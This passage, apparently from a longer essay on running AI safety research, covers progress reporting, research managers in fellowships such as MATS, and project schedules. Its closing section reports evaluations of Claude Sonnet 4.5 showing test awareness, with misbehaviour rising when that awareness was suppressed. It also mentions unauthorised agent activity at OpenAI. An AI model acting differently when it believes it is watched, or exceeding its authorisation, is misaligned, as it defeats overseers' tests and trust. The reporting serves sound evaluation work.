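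A team can publish honest updates and still fail to ask whether its project is worth continuing. This update appeared during months in which, Nanda later said, he had learned little. Most of its items concerned how to train, measure or study sparse autoencoders. Only the item on steering a model's behaviour came close to addressing what people could do with them, and its results were mixed. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported their comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes in the same informal format, so the format had not prevented the team from reporting such tests.

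Outsiders also see only what a team chooses to publish. A company can publish dozens of small negative results about its methods and withhold one that would embarrass it.

### Arguments for reporting less

Under Perez's rules, a researcher might spend nearly four hours a week on reporting: 50 minutes on daily posts, up to an hour on slides, and two hours in meetings, one with him and one with other collaborators. That is about a tenth of a 40-hour week, or almost a fifth of a 20-hour week. The team can recover some of this time by reusing the slides and experiment pages when it writes the paper. Perez also lets people post less often later in a project if the updates become too much.

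A more serious worry is that people will choose work that looks good in a daily post. Someone who has run six experiments has plenty to write, while someone who has spent the day working out why the question is badly posed may feel they have nothing. Perez's standards could make this worse, because he gives 45% of his weighting to speed of implementation and thinks an hour a week should feel too short to discuss all of a strong collaborator's results.

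He does expect that person to select the results that affect a decision, and a post can report thinking as well as experiments. In one entry, Kwa reports that he and a colleague found a counterexample to an idea for extending a theoretical result. The entry contains no plot, but it gives everyone involved a reason to stop relying on the idea. The objection is still strong for mathematical and conceptual projects, where a week may pass without even a counterexample. A weekly conversation is probably enough for those.

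Counts are easy to manipulate once somebody rewards them (Goodhart's law). If a supervisor praises people for running many experiments, a researcher can test ten slightly different prompts and report ten experiments. Rewarding papers can also distort research. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda warns that people who aim at a conference from the start may choose questions because they look good, or collect evidence that reviewers like instead of finding out what is true. For someone testing a hypothesis, he suggests asking "what am I learning and is it relevant?", which is much harder to game by running more experiments.

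The report should include the number of experiments the team ran. If a team tries 20 useless prompts, one may score well by chance, and a supervisor who sees only that prompt can't tell whether it really works.

Perez agrees that senior researchers need less reporting. He lets anyone who has been first or joint first author of at least two machine learning papers work more independently, and is happy with weekly meetings and occasional messages. That seems right for choosing the next experiment, which experience should improve, but experience may not protect people from every kind of mistake. Seniority hardly improved the time estimates in Brauer's group, and a promising score can have a trivial explanation that anyone could miss without looking at the examples behind it. An experienced researcher can probably skip the daily posts, but should still show somebody the raw results every week.

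## What research managers do

In a fellowship, the person who checks on a project between meetings with the mentor is often a research manager. Research managers help with planning and coordination and usually leave scientific judgements to the mentor. The job is easy to confuse with several others. The table shows how people in different roles might respond to the weekly update from the team studying test awareness, which was waiting for access to a second source of transcripts and suspected that small letters were revealing the answers.

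| Role | Main responsibility | Possible response to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor | The quality of the science | Judges whether the small letters could explain the result |
| Team lead | Doing research and directing the rest of the team | Asks a teammate to capitalise the messages and rerun the model |
| Research manager | Planning, communication and removing obstacles | Chases the second source and asks what the team will do if it never replies |
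| Programme manager | Dates, selection and budget for the whole programme | Decides whether the team can hand in its research plan late |
| Coach | A person's habits, wellbeing and career | Talks to a fellow who has worked three weekends in a row |

One person often does several of these jobs. In 2023 MATS staff coached fellows on productivity and careers, but only those who asked for it. Two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so it was hard to spot what their projects had in common. That autumn MATS tried another arrangement with Ethan Perez's fellows. A staff member met each of them every week to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing it needed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez, then summarised the answers in a weekly report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of his one-to-one check-ins and wished they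 had started sooner. MATS made this arrangement its main form of support from the next programme on.

### One title, several jobs

At the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit near Harvard that runs fellowships, research management takes up 70% of the job and programme management the rest, according to its 2026 advert *Research Manager, AI Safety*. CBAI expects its managers to meet fellows often, comment on their research, interview applicants, design reading groups, invite speakers and write a weekly brief on new developments. Maite, its director of operations, thought the work could suit people from teaching or research coordination.

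The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. It supports affiliated researchers who have no line manager, and CLR's *Open Position* describes the research manager as their main source of regular support. Research managers at the UK AI Security Institute have a significantly different balance of duties from those at MATS. The institute's researchers already have jobs, so its managers presumably spend less time helping with job applications.

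The closest equivalent to a research manager in an AI company is probably a technical program manager, like the one among OpenAI's mentors. Company researchers can also get this kind of help from outside. Perez did at Anthropic, where someone who worked for MATS wrote the weekly reports on his fellows.

### A manager's week

In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes working as a research manager at MATS in London in 2025, mostly with fellows who had stayed on after the main programme. He had spent the previous ten years in technical jobs in finance.

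One research manager met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week. They discussed progress and wellbeing, talked through results, planned experiments, looked for weaknesses in proposals and set goals for the next week. They also prepared for the meeting with the mentor by working out what the fellow was unsure about and what the mentor needed to decide. A fellow who has prepared this way can use the mentor meeting to discuss a doubtful result instead of recounting the week.

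Follow-up work took about another hour per fellow, though this varied a lot from week to week. Holmes commented on project plans and draft papers, tidied up meeting notes for mentors, reviewed job and grant applications, and sorted out problems with computing or expenses. He also helped fellows prepare for the programme's milestones, such as a written research plan and a final presentation. With some fellows, his role was little more than a weekly progress check.

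Holmes's routine takes an hour and a half a week per fellow, or nine hours for six fellows. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, assumes that each manager has roughly six. Some managers may have many more. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025), a job advert, describes a team of three or four managers supporting between 20 and 64 fellows, or five to 21 each. With 21 fellows, Holmes's routine would take about 32 hours a week, not counting conversations with mentors.

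Research managers spend much of their remaining time on other work. Holmes wrote progress summaries for mentors, organized talks and lab visits, looked for new offices and set up a catering system. By the end he also supervised other managers and spent less than half his time on direct research management. He ran a weekly session in which the London managers discussed difficult cases with the names removed.

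Managers hear things that mentors don't, because fellows have a reason to hide problems from mentors. A mentor's opinion can affect whether a fellow stays on, and sometimes whether an outside funder supports them. One fellow told MATS that the best thing about having a manager was being able to talk safely about dilemmas and confusions. But one mentor told MATS that it was nice to get updates from a second person, in case the fellow was leaving something out. A manager can't fully satisfy both. Holmes removed anything sensitive from his notes before passing them on, and MATS planned to share information with mentors only if the fellow agreed. It seems fair to tell fellows at the first meeting what the manager will pass on.

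Readers of MATS's account also debated who should write the reports to mentors. One commenter wanted managers to hand the task over to fellows during the programme, because keeping a supervisor informed is an important research skill. A MATS staff member agreed that it is important but said that fellows have only ten weeks to complete a project and can learn the skill elsewhere. Someone who used to write the reports for Perez found it a good compromise to have the fellows edit them before sending them. Editing takes a few minutes and lets fellows remove anything they said in confidence.

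### Too much support and too little criticism

Holmes also tries to challenge fellows' plans, conclusions and theories of change. This comes less naturally to him than helping, and he has to remind himself that a manager who is too deferential fails the fellow. He thinks a fellow who gets a lot of support but little criticism early in a project can end up doing unfruitful work, such as running experiments that reveal nothing.

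He doesn't describe a particular case, but this could happen because support speeds up whatever the fellow is already doing. Suppose a fellow studying test awareness wants to try 20 more prompts. A supportive manager finds extra money for computing, suggests a goal of four prompts a day, and congratulates the fellow on Friday for reaching it. The fellow still doesn't know whether the model is just noticing small letters. A more critical manager asks on Monday what the fellow would do differently if the new prompts scored 80% instead of 88%, and suggests postponing them if the answer is "nothing".

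That question is much more useful in week 3 than in week 9, when the team has written half a paper based on its prompts and has no time to start again. The manager also doesn't need to know much about prompting to ask it.

Criticism can also do harm, because a manager can raise doubts much faster than a fellow can answer them. The fellow may end up like the junior researchers Perez describes, who felt that no idea was worth trying. The manager in the example avoids this by asking about one decision the fellow has to make that day. A general worry about whether test awareness matters would be harder to act on, and the fellow should probably take it to the mentor.

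### What MATS has measured

The most detailed figures come from MATS's survey of its ten-week winter 2023–24 programme. Of the 56 fellows who answered, 92% had met a research manager at least once, and on average they rated their likelihood of recommending the service at 7.9 out of 10. MATS also asked fellows and about 15 mentors to estimate what the service had done for them.

| Estimate | Fellows, average | Fellows, median | Mentors, average | Mentors, median |
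|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra amount accomplished | 14% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Extra productive hours over ten weeks | 21 | 10 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Grant they would have accepted instead | $1,711 | $1,000 | $5,900 | $3,000 |

These are people's guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and MATS had no comparison group of similar fellows without a manager. The guesses are also inconsistent. MATS considers the first two questions functionally similar, but for someone who works 40 hours a week, 14% of ten weeks is 56 hours, not 21. Managers may have helped fellows choose better experiments without adding to their hours, but it is at least as likely that people answer questions about percentages loosely.

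The difference changes the estimate of a manager's value. Filan uses a higher average of 18%, which implies that a manager of six fellows adds about as much as one additional fellow (6 × 0.18 ≈ 1.1). He says it is plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value. With the survey's figure of 21 hours, the manager adds only about a third as much as an additional fellow (6 × 21 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.3).

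The average gain in hours is about twice the median, so a minority of fellows reported much of the benefit. A commenter on the MATS post where Filan gives his estimate said that a manager had improved their research productivity and later prospects by more than 100%. The median fellow rated research management a small part of the programme's value and mentorship a significant part. Alumni gave similar answers in 2025. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 13 credited the programme's effect on them to one-to-one support from MATS's team, while 32 named better skills and 21 a reference from their mentor.

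The dollar figures can be roughly compared with managers' salaries. MATS's current advert, *Research Manager* (2026), offers between $130,000 and $180,000 a year in Berkeley. Ten weeks at the middle of that range costs about $30,000, or $5,000 per fellow for six fellows. The grants that fellows and mentors would have accepted come to about $184,000 in total, or $3,300 per fellow. By this measure, research management is worth its cost only if managers spend at least a third of their time on other useful work, as Holmes did. But the salaries are more recent than the survey, and the amount a student would accept is a poor measure of the research's value.

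Some of the benefit would have occurred without managers. All the mentors thought they could have provided some of the same help, and 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have spent the time, while the other 57% said they probably wouldn't have. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have stepped in and done a better job than the manager.

Filan also sees managers as a way to relieve the shortage of good mentors, but the survey supports this only weakly. Fellows estimated that a typical mentor spent two hours a week with each of them, or 20 hours over the programme. The average mentor gained about nine productive hours from having a manager, less than half the time needed to take on another fellow. Managers seem mostly to have given fellows help they would not otherwise have had.

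The survey also casts some doubt on whether the new arrangement was better for fellows than the optional coaching it replaced. In summer 2023, 49 of 60 fellows used the coaching, for an average of 3.4 hours each. MATS reports that they gave it the same 7.9 out of 10 and credited it with an average of 22 extra hours, over a shorter programme. The comparison is crude because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that mentors gained more from the change than fellows did.

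Many of the things fellows said had helped were small and practical. Managers had followed up on tasks fellows were putting off, gone over what they had achieved that week, or set up their cloud computing. One fellow realized while talking to his manager that he was almost constantly short of sleep. Others mentioned emotional support, or being asked why their research direction mattered.

MATS found that managers were more helpful in the four-month extension that followed, largely because mentors were less involved by then. Some junior fellows had rarely worked with a manager and weren't sure how to get the most out of one, which is easy to fix by giving fellows a list of what managers do. MATS also concluded that many fellows would have benefited from more project management, such as setting milestones and planning around conference deadlines. Only 16 people answered the survey at the end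 of the extension, and 18 took part in the follow-up.

### How much a manager needs to know

Holmes thinks a manager can often do without a deep technical understanding of a fellow's work. He has sometimes been surprisingly useful while discussing a project in the abstract, as "The Project With Alice", by getting the fellow to think about priorities, collaboration and uncertainties. But he wants managers to know the field well enough to see where a project fits. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) similarly suggests in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* that project managers and executive coaches could do the job very well.

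Other managers at MATS wrote in a hiring post that a research manager needs research experience to give useful feedback and "can't simply be friendly and supportive without any technical background". In the 2023–24 survey, 40% of mentors with a manager said the manager could have more research experience, though all but one wanted to keep working with the same person.

Both sides can point to examples from earlier projects. An outsider with no technical knowledge could have asked Google DeepMind's team much sooner what sparse autoencoders were useful for. But someone who has never analysed an experiment would probably not notice that a score of 44 out of 50 has a margin of error of nine percentage points. A manager who can't judge experiments may also find it harder to tell a fellow's good excuse from a bad one.

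How much a research manager needs to know about the subject depends mainly on the mentor. In MATS's *Summer 2025* programme, fellows could expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and the mentor could catch a statistical mistake. CLR's affiliates have no such supervisor, so CLR wants a manager who already knows enough about the subject to discuss their work usefully. For the same reason, a manager's subject knowledge matters more at MATS once mentors become less involved.

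A programme with several managers can also hire people with different strengths. Managers at MATS sometimes compare their strengths by dividing 15 points among four skills. Holmes gave himself six for managing people, four for research supervision, three for project management and two for life coaching. MATS's staff include a machine learning engineer with a PhD and a former American diplomat. In its current advert, MATS asks for two to five years' experience in any mix of fields such as project management, technical research, policy and mentoring. Matching fellows with managers is difficult, since a fellow who needs debugging help gets little from a manager whose main strength is career advice.

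### Whether managers are scarce

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours described research management as a substantial bottleneck. It explained that the job requires management experience, good interpersonal skills and some knowledge of AI safety, and that people with the right motivation usually want to do research themselves.

This explanation is plausible, but much of the public evidence for a shortage comes from one person. 80,000 Hours was reporting a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, though it added that other leaders had made similar points. In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, repeated the claim and also cited Kidd. He is in a good position to know because MATS has been hiring managers for years, but that also means he benefits if more people apply.

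MATS's broader research leaves it unclear how much demand there is for research managers in particular. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who stressed a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise junior ones. They also reported growing demand for "Amplifiers", a broad group that includes research managers and others who help research along, run projects across organizations or turn technical work into policy. MATS calls the results impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it hasn't formally checked the forecasts in its 2024 version. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that support the field, said that competent generalists such as programme managers were among its biggest gaps. They said this while announcing a residency to train such people.

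Pay gives some independent evidence on whether research managers are scarce. The maximum salary MATS offered senior research managers in London rose from £130,000 in December 2025 to £150,000 by October 2026, while the maximum in Berkeley stayed at $200,000. The 15% rise could indicate a shortage in London, although MATS may have changed the job or its pay scale. The number of qualified applicants per vacancy and how long vacancies stay open would be better evidence.

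The LessWrong post proposes attracting more people to research management by having a researcher without a permanent job manage five research groups for about three months, then return to research. Each group would have a mentor and three or four junior researchers. The writer, who had managed six groups on the MARS programme, thinks this is a much faster way to learn how teams succeed and fail than joining five projects in turn, which would take over a year. It also introduces the researcher to five mentors who may later hire or recommend them.

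The writer acknowledges that this isn't a fair comparison, because the post only briefly makes the case for doing research instead. The writer also notes that contract managers make no progress on their own agenda, may lose momentum on current projects and can find the work emotionally draining. The post recommends the role mainly for people who already have a first-author paper.

This could work well for those people, but it helps the programmes less. At 1.5 hours a week each, 15 to 20 junior researchers would take up 23 to 30 hours of a new manager's week, leaving little time to learn the job. If most contract managers then went back to research, the programme would have to train replacements for every cohort, which would take up its experienced managers' time.

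## Fitting a project into a fixed-length fellowship

A team that falls behind can usually take longer, bring in more people or reduce the scope. A fellow can't move the end date and rarely gets extra help, so they have to reduce the scope. Most fellows are also new to research, which makes them slower and less able to judge what they can safely leave out.

### Six programmes compared

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says its winter 2027 fellows will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, while MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme. Astra, which Constellation runs in Berkeley, now lasts five months, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*. The January 2026 version lasted three months, and high performers could qualify for up to three more, according to the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2025).

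SPAR is the only part-time programme of the six. Participants choose to work between 5 and 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. They must also hand in a midterm and a final report, according to *Mentor*, a 2025 call for supervisors.

| Programme | Length | Hours a week | Who works on a project | Expected output | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 or 12 weeks | 40 | Usually one fellow, sometimes several with the same mentor | A research plan and a presentation | 6 to 12 months |
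| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full-time | Three or four people | A submitted paper | None advertised |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | 40 | No fixed size | A public output, such as a paper | Possible |
| Astra | 5 months | Full-time | A fellow with a mentor | Research findings | Up to 3 months in the earlier version |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | Full-time | A fellow with an outside mentor | Usually a paper or policy brief | Up to 6 months |
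| SPAR | 3 months | 5 to 20 | Varies | Midterm and final reports | Possible |

If full-time means 40 hours a week, a Pivotal fellow has 360 hours and a MATS fellow on a 12-week programme has 480. A LASR team of four has 2,080 hours between them, while a SPAR participant has between 65 and 260. A project that suits a LASR team would be far too big for one person at MATS, although the two programmes are about the same length.

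### A 12-week schedule

Suppose a fellow has 12 weeks to produce a paper. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing and notes that a first paper usually takes the longer end of that range. Nanda similarly advises starting to write a month before a deadline. A new fellow should therefore keep four weeks for writing. If settling in takes a week and exploration is limited to two weeks, five weeks remain for testing a hypothesis.

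| Weeks | Work | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get access to models and code, read the closest papers | Which two or three ideas to try |
| 2–3 | Explore | End of week 3: is there a hypothesis that five weeks can test? |
| 4–8 | Test the hypothesis | End of week 4: continue or pivot? End of week 8: which claims do the results support? |
| 9–12 | Write the paper and run missing experiments | Where to submit it, and who continues the work |

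A fellow who starts an experiment every weekday evening can get about 25 results in five weeks, but setting up and interpreting experiments also takes time. Work in Brauer's research group takes 1.7 times as long as planned on average. At that rate, five weeks is enough for about three weeks of planned work (5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.9), which is roughly one comparison between a method and a baseline on existing data, with a check or two for trivial explanations.

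The project on test awareness doesn't fit into a 12-week fellowship. Its three researchers collect about 100 transcripts a week, so a fellow working alone at the same pace would need the whole fellowship to collect 400. The fellow should look for a mentor whose group already has suitable transcripts. The team planned two weeks for experiments and analysis. At Brauer's ratio, that work would take about three and a half weeks, and perhaps longer for one person. This would leave a little time to check whether something like small letters explains the result.

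Settling in, exploring and writing take seven weeks on this schedule, however long the programme lasts. A ten-week MATS fellowship therefore leaves three weeks for testing, compared with five in a twelve-week programme, so shortening the programme by a sixth cuts testing time by two-fifths. Pivotal's nine weeks leave two for testing, Anthropic's four months about ten, and Astra's five months about fifteen. A SPAR participant who works 20 hours a week for three months puts in the equivalent of six and a half full-time weeks, which would leave no time for testing.

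Anthropic originally planned a longer fellowship of six months for its first cohort, in 2025, and aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. That schedule would have left about 19 weeks for testing.

People in the shorter programmes have to save time. They can start with a question that somebody else has already explored, or write something shorter than a paper.

### The last week for a pivot

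A fellow whose hypothesis fails can pivot only if there is enough time left to get a result on the new question and write it up. Suppose the fellow already has a second idea from the exploration weeks, and its smallest useful result needs two weeks of planned work. At Brauer's ratio, this takes about 3.4 weeks. Writing starts after week 8, so the fellow has to pivot by the middle of week 5 (8 − 3.4 = 4.6). If the fellow has weekly meetings on Fridays, the last one that leaves enough time to pivot is at the end of week 4.

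| Planned work for the new result | Latest pivot with four weeks of writing | Latest pivot with two weeks of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | End of week 6 | End of week 8 |
| 2 weeks | End of week 4 | End of week 6 |
| 3 weeks | End of week 2 | End of week 4 |

By the end of week 4, the fellow will have been testing the hypothesis for only a week, so that week should go to the experiment most likely to disprove it. At that point, the fellow can still switch to a smaller question that uses the same data and code. After week 6, it is probably better to write up the failed hypothesis than to start again. A fellow could plan to gain two weeks by writing faster, but few first-time authors manage that.

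This makes the traditional MATS milestone, a research plan submitted around week 6 of 12, rather late. A mentor who first learns from the plan that the question is a poor one can suggest only a very small replacement. The mentor and fellow should agree on a one-page version of the plan by the end of week 3, even if the official one comes later.

The dates matter less to a fellow who doesn't need a paper by week 12. MATS asks for a presentation, which takes much less time to prepare, and most of its fellows continue into an extension.

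### Who chooses the question

Programmes can save exploration time by having the mentor choose the question. SPAR publishes its mentors' projects before anyone applies. In one of MATS's autumn groups, on benchmarks for defending against cyberattacks, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. Fellows could then spend the two exploration weeks on testing, but they get less practice at choosing problems and depend on the mentor having chosen well.

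GovAI gives its fellows more freedom, letting them explore AI governance for two weeks before they settle on a proposal with their supervisors, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. One biosecurity mentor at MATS also lets fellows choose their project if he agrees it is useful and viable, and they may try several projects in the first week. Other mentors offer a short list of projects, which avoids the worst choices and still lets fellows pick something they care about.

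Some programmes build in a short trial. Anthropic's mentors at MATS pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try them before ranking their preferences. The programme assigns projects from week 2, and each project's primary mentor mainly decides its milestones. LASR Labs also spends a week assessing projects, arguing that equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. A fellow who tries three projects in a week has less than two days for each. In that time they can discover that the data are unusable, but they can seldom tell whether the idea works.

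Nanda's MATS group runs the trial before the final selection. For summer 2026 it planned a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 candidates, of whom about eight would go on to 12 weeks of research in person. The trial takes about 160 person-weeks, compared with about 96 for the research. Most of that trial time comes from candidates who won't get a place, though they do get five weeks of research experience. The selected fellows could save two weeks by continuing with a question from the trial. Nanda also sees how candidates cope when they don't yet have a hypothesis, which he can't learn from a coding test or an interview.

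Most MATS fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. If one idea fails, they still have something else to show. This arrangement probably suits mathematical work better than experiments that need weeks of preparation.

Writing a research plan makes the fellow state the choice explicitly. According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, the plan that MATS introduced in 2023 had to contain a threat model (an account of how AI could cause the harm), a theory of change and a "SMART" plan, meaning one with specific, measurable and dated goals. It would also help to include the last date on which the fellow could switch to another question, and what that question would be.

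### Extensions

A fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement to get an extension at MATS. Reviewers also assess the milestones from the first 12 weeks without knowing whose they are. The research plan is therefore partly an application, which gives the fellow a reason to sound more confident than the evidence justifies. The fellow can be more honest in the one-page plan from week 3 if only the mentor sees it.

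In early 2026 MATS estimated that about 75% of fellows continue into an extension, and that extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. It reports accepting about 80% of those who apply, and the two rates together imply that about 94% of fellows apply (0.75 ÷ 0.80). The announcement for the autumn programme makes the stronger claim that over 80% of all fellows receive an extension, so applicants should check whether a percentage refers to all fellows or only to those who apply. Pivotal accepted about 90% of extension requests in its last cohort.

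With rates this high, the first 12 weeks are more like a long trial than a complete project. A fellow who expects to stay can spend some of the weeks set aside for writing on more experiments, but risks ending week 12 with no extension and no draft. A sensible compromise is to write a short report of the main result and its weaknesses by week 12, then turn it into a paper during the extension.

### Papers, jobs and selection effects

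In August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, or about one for every three alumni. The share of alumni with a publication could be higher than a third, because most papers have several authors, or lower, if a minority wrote most of them. MATS reported that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 worked in AI safety or security, compared with the 80% it reported a few months earlier for those who finished before 2025. The newer alumni may have had less time to find jobs, or the jobs may have become harder to get.

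The two sets of figures for Anthropic's fellows measure different outcomes. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had "produced papers" and over 40% had received a full-time offer. By the autumn, the figures were over 65% who had published work and over 35% who had joined the company. Because fellows can write papers without publishing them and turn down offers, the lower figures don't establish that the programme became less successful as it grew, though it may have.

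The other programmes publish less about their outcomes. Constellation says over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Robertson (2024), announcing a later round of LASR, reported that four of LASR's five 2023 groups had papers accepted at workshops or conferences, so the number of groups is at least clear.

These numbers depend heavily on who gets in. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of applicants. If 75% of a programme's alumni had a safety job, but 60% would have found one anyway, the programme would have raised the share by only 15 percentage points, and most of the 75% would reflect good selection. Nobody knows how many fellows would actually have found a safety job without a fellowship.

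A programme could get a better estimate by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. Nanda's group is well suited to this because the 24 or so candidates who leave after the trial have done the same five weeks of work as the eight who stay. Comparing the weakest successful candidates with the strongest unsuccessful ones would remove some of the selection effect. However, only a few people would be that close to the cutoff each year, so a useful comparison would take many cohorts.

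Fellows' ratings are even weaker evidence. Pivotal's fellows rate its quality 8.8 out of 10, but Pivotal cautions that satisfaction scores are easy to game and aren't the same as research impact.

### What a fixed end is good for

A fixed end date pushes people to finish. Without one, a new researcher can always justify another experiment, and many projects would never reach the writing stage, where gaps in the evidence become obvious. LASR builds its programme around submitting a paper, partly because participants can use the paper to show employers that they can do research.

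A fixed term also lets mentors assess fellows. Aryan Bhatt, who now runs a team at Redwood Research, says his work with Buck Shlegeris during Astra eventually led to his job there. Michael Chen worked as a fellow with METR, an organization that tests AI models, and joined its policy team straight afterward. Constellation chose these testimonials, so they show that a fellowship can lead to a job but not how often it does.

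Mentors probably learn more from how a fellow works than from the result. Suppose 30% of fellows would become strong independent researchers, and that 70% of them get a clear result in 12 weeks, compared with 45% of the others. A clear result raises the chance that a fellow is one of the strong ones only from 30% to 40%, and the lack of one lowers it to 19%. Much of the difference between fellows' results in 12 weeks comes from luck and the choice of question. Mentors can also see how a fellow works in ways the final poster may not show, such as whether they notice a flaw in their own data.

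### What it costs

The main drawback is that fellows may choose low-risk questions. Suppose a low-risk question has an 80% chance of a publishable result within five weeks, and an ambitious one has a 25% chance of a result worth five times as much. The ambitious question is worth more on average (1.25 compared with 0.8), but a fellow who needs a paper for the next job application will sensibly choose the low-risk one. Nanda's warning that conference papers can distort the choice of question applies especially to such fellows.

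Generous extensions reduce this pressure, provided that fellows whose hypotheses failed can also get them. An 80% acceptance rate is fairly high, but much of the pressure would remain if most of the rejected 20% had attempted something difficult. MATS could show whether this is so by publishing the acceptance rate for fellows with negative results. Mentors can also say what they prefer. For example, a MATS group working on physical defences against engineered pathogens asks for fellows who are happy to change direction in response to findings.

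The other drawback is unfinished work. Anthropic's mentors at MATS say their fellows frequently receive funding and mentorship afterwards to complete their projects, and that these usually end in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. Ten or 12 weeks is evidently often too short for the projects these mentors propose. Similarly, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began developing a scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo during the Astra programme, and it eventually became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. If they had judged the work by what was ready on the last day, they might have dropped it.

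They could continue because they stayed together and later co-founded an organization, but many fellows go straight into jobs on other subjects. If a quarter of a MATS cohort of 120 doesn't continue, 30 people leave at once, and someone working alone may be the only person who understands the code. LASR's teams face less of this risk because three or four people know each project, and many alumni have kept working with their supervisors.

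A fellow can limit the loss by spending half a day in week 11 on a handover. The mentor needs the data, code that runs on another computer, and a page explaining what the results support and which experiment to run next. Week 12 is too late because the mentor needs time to try running the code while the fellow is still there to fix it.

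## Safety research on a company's launch schedule

Safety researchers at an AI company also work towards a date they didn't choose, the release of the company's next model. Each model goes through a launch cycle of training, testing, a release decision and release. Researchers have to finish some of their work before the release, while other work needs only the new model. Unlike the last day of a fellowship, a company's dates can move, and in the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic moved theirs for safety reasons.

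### The launch cycle

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what safety researchers did at each stage.

| Stage | What safety researchers do | What the results can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Test successive versions of the model | The rest of the training |
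| Trial use by staff | Collect reports and monitor a sample of the model's actions | The training and the later tests |
| Assessment before release | Run the full set of tests on the final version and share a late version with outside groups | The safeguards and the release decision |
| System card | Write up the methods, results and doubts | What outsiders know about the model |
| After release | Watch how the model behaves in real use | The safeguards and the tests for the next model |

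During training, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points. Some had gone through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions, which lacked that training and so showed what the model could do when it didn't refuse. One snapshot did best on biology and another on hacking, so Anthropic based its assessment of dangerous abilities on the highest score any snapshot reached.

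Anthropic's staff began using early snapshots of the new model late in its training. The company asked them to report worrying behaviour and received hundreds of observations. It also had an older model check about 10% of the new model's actions as a coding assistant.

Managers make the release decision using evidence from researchers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, oversaw the decision on safeguards. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a committee of its board.

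Problems can still come to light much later. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### What has to be ready on the day

A team can decide whether a piece of work should be done before the launch by asking what would happen if the result arrived a month late. The table applies this question to four pieces of work on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

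| Work | If the result came a month after release |
|---|---|
| Test how much the model could help someone build a biological weapon | Anthropic would have chosen its safeguards without knowing what they had to prevent |
| Check whether good behaviour in tests depends on recognising them | Anthropic and its readers would have trusted the scores too much for a month |
| Find out which part of the training made the model notice tests | The next model's training might repeat the problem, but little would change for this one |
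| Invent a better test of whether the model's written reasoning reflects its real reasons | This launch would be unaffected, because nobody had such a test yet |

The first two rows are launch work. The other two are research that uses the new model, and a team that squeezes them into the last weeks before a release will probably do them badly. The last row is the clearest example. Anthropic's best earlier tests of written reasoning relied on subtle kinds of misbehaviour that its recent models no longer regularly showed, so the results were no longer informative. The company therefore released the model without a proper test of its written reasoning and listed the subject as an open question.

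### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic got much of its earliest evidence from automated audits. In each audit, one model sets up a situation, plays the people in it and tries to get the new model to misbehave. A second model then grades the conversation. The auditors worked from about 400 short scenario descriptions and ran more than 600 investigations of each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better on misaligned behaviour than Claude Sonnet 4, which had been Anthropic's best model on this measure.

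But in about 13% of the conversations, the new model refused to play along or pointed out that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic saw the first signs of this, it added a filter that rejected unrealistic messages before they reached the new model. The filter reduced test awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

Discarding every conversation in which the model mentioned a test would have been enough only if the model always mentioned its suspicions, so some of the researchers looked at its internal activity instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one. Several of the latents that had become much more active on tests of misalignment represented fake or fictional content.

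This led to the steering experiment that Google DeepMind later used as an example. The researchers suppressed each of 14 patterns, ten from autoencoders and four from contrasting prompts, on 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Without suppression, the model mentioned a test in over 80 scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the patterns made it mention tests less often. The misbehaviour rate rose to roughly 8% at most, and for most patterns it was between 1% and 5%, or zero.

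As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen latents, and the model never misbehaved. This makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance would have produced the same result. The control doesn't rule out that a pattern also contained something related to misbehaviour, though Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour.

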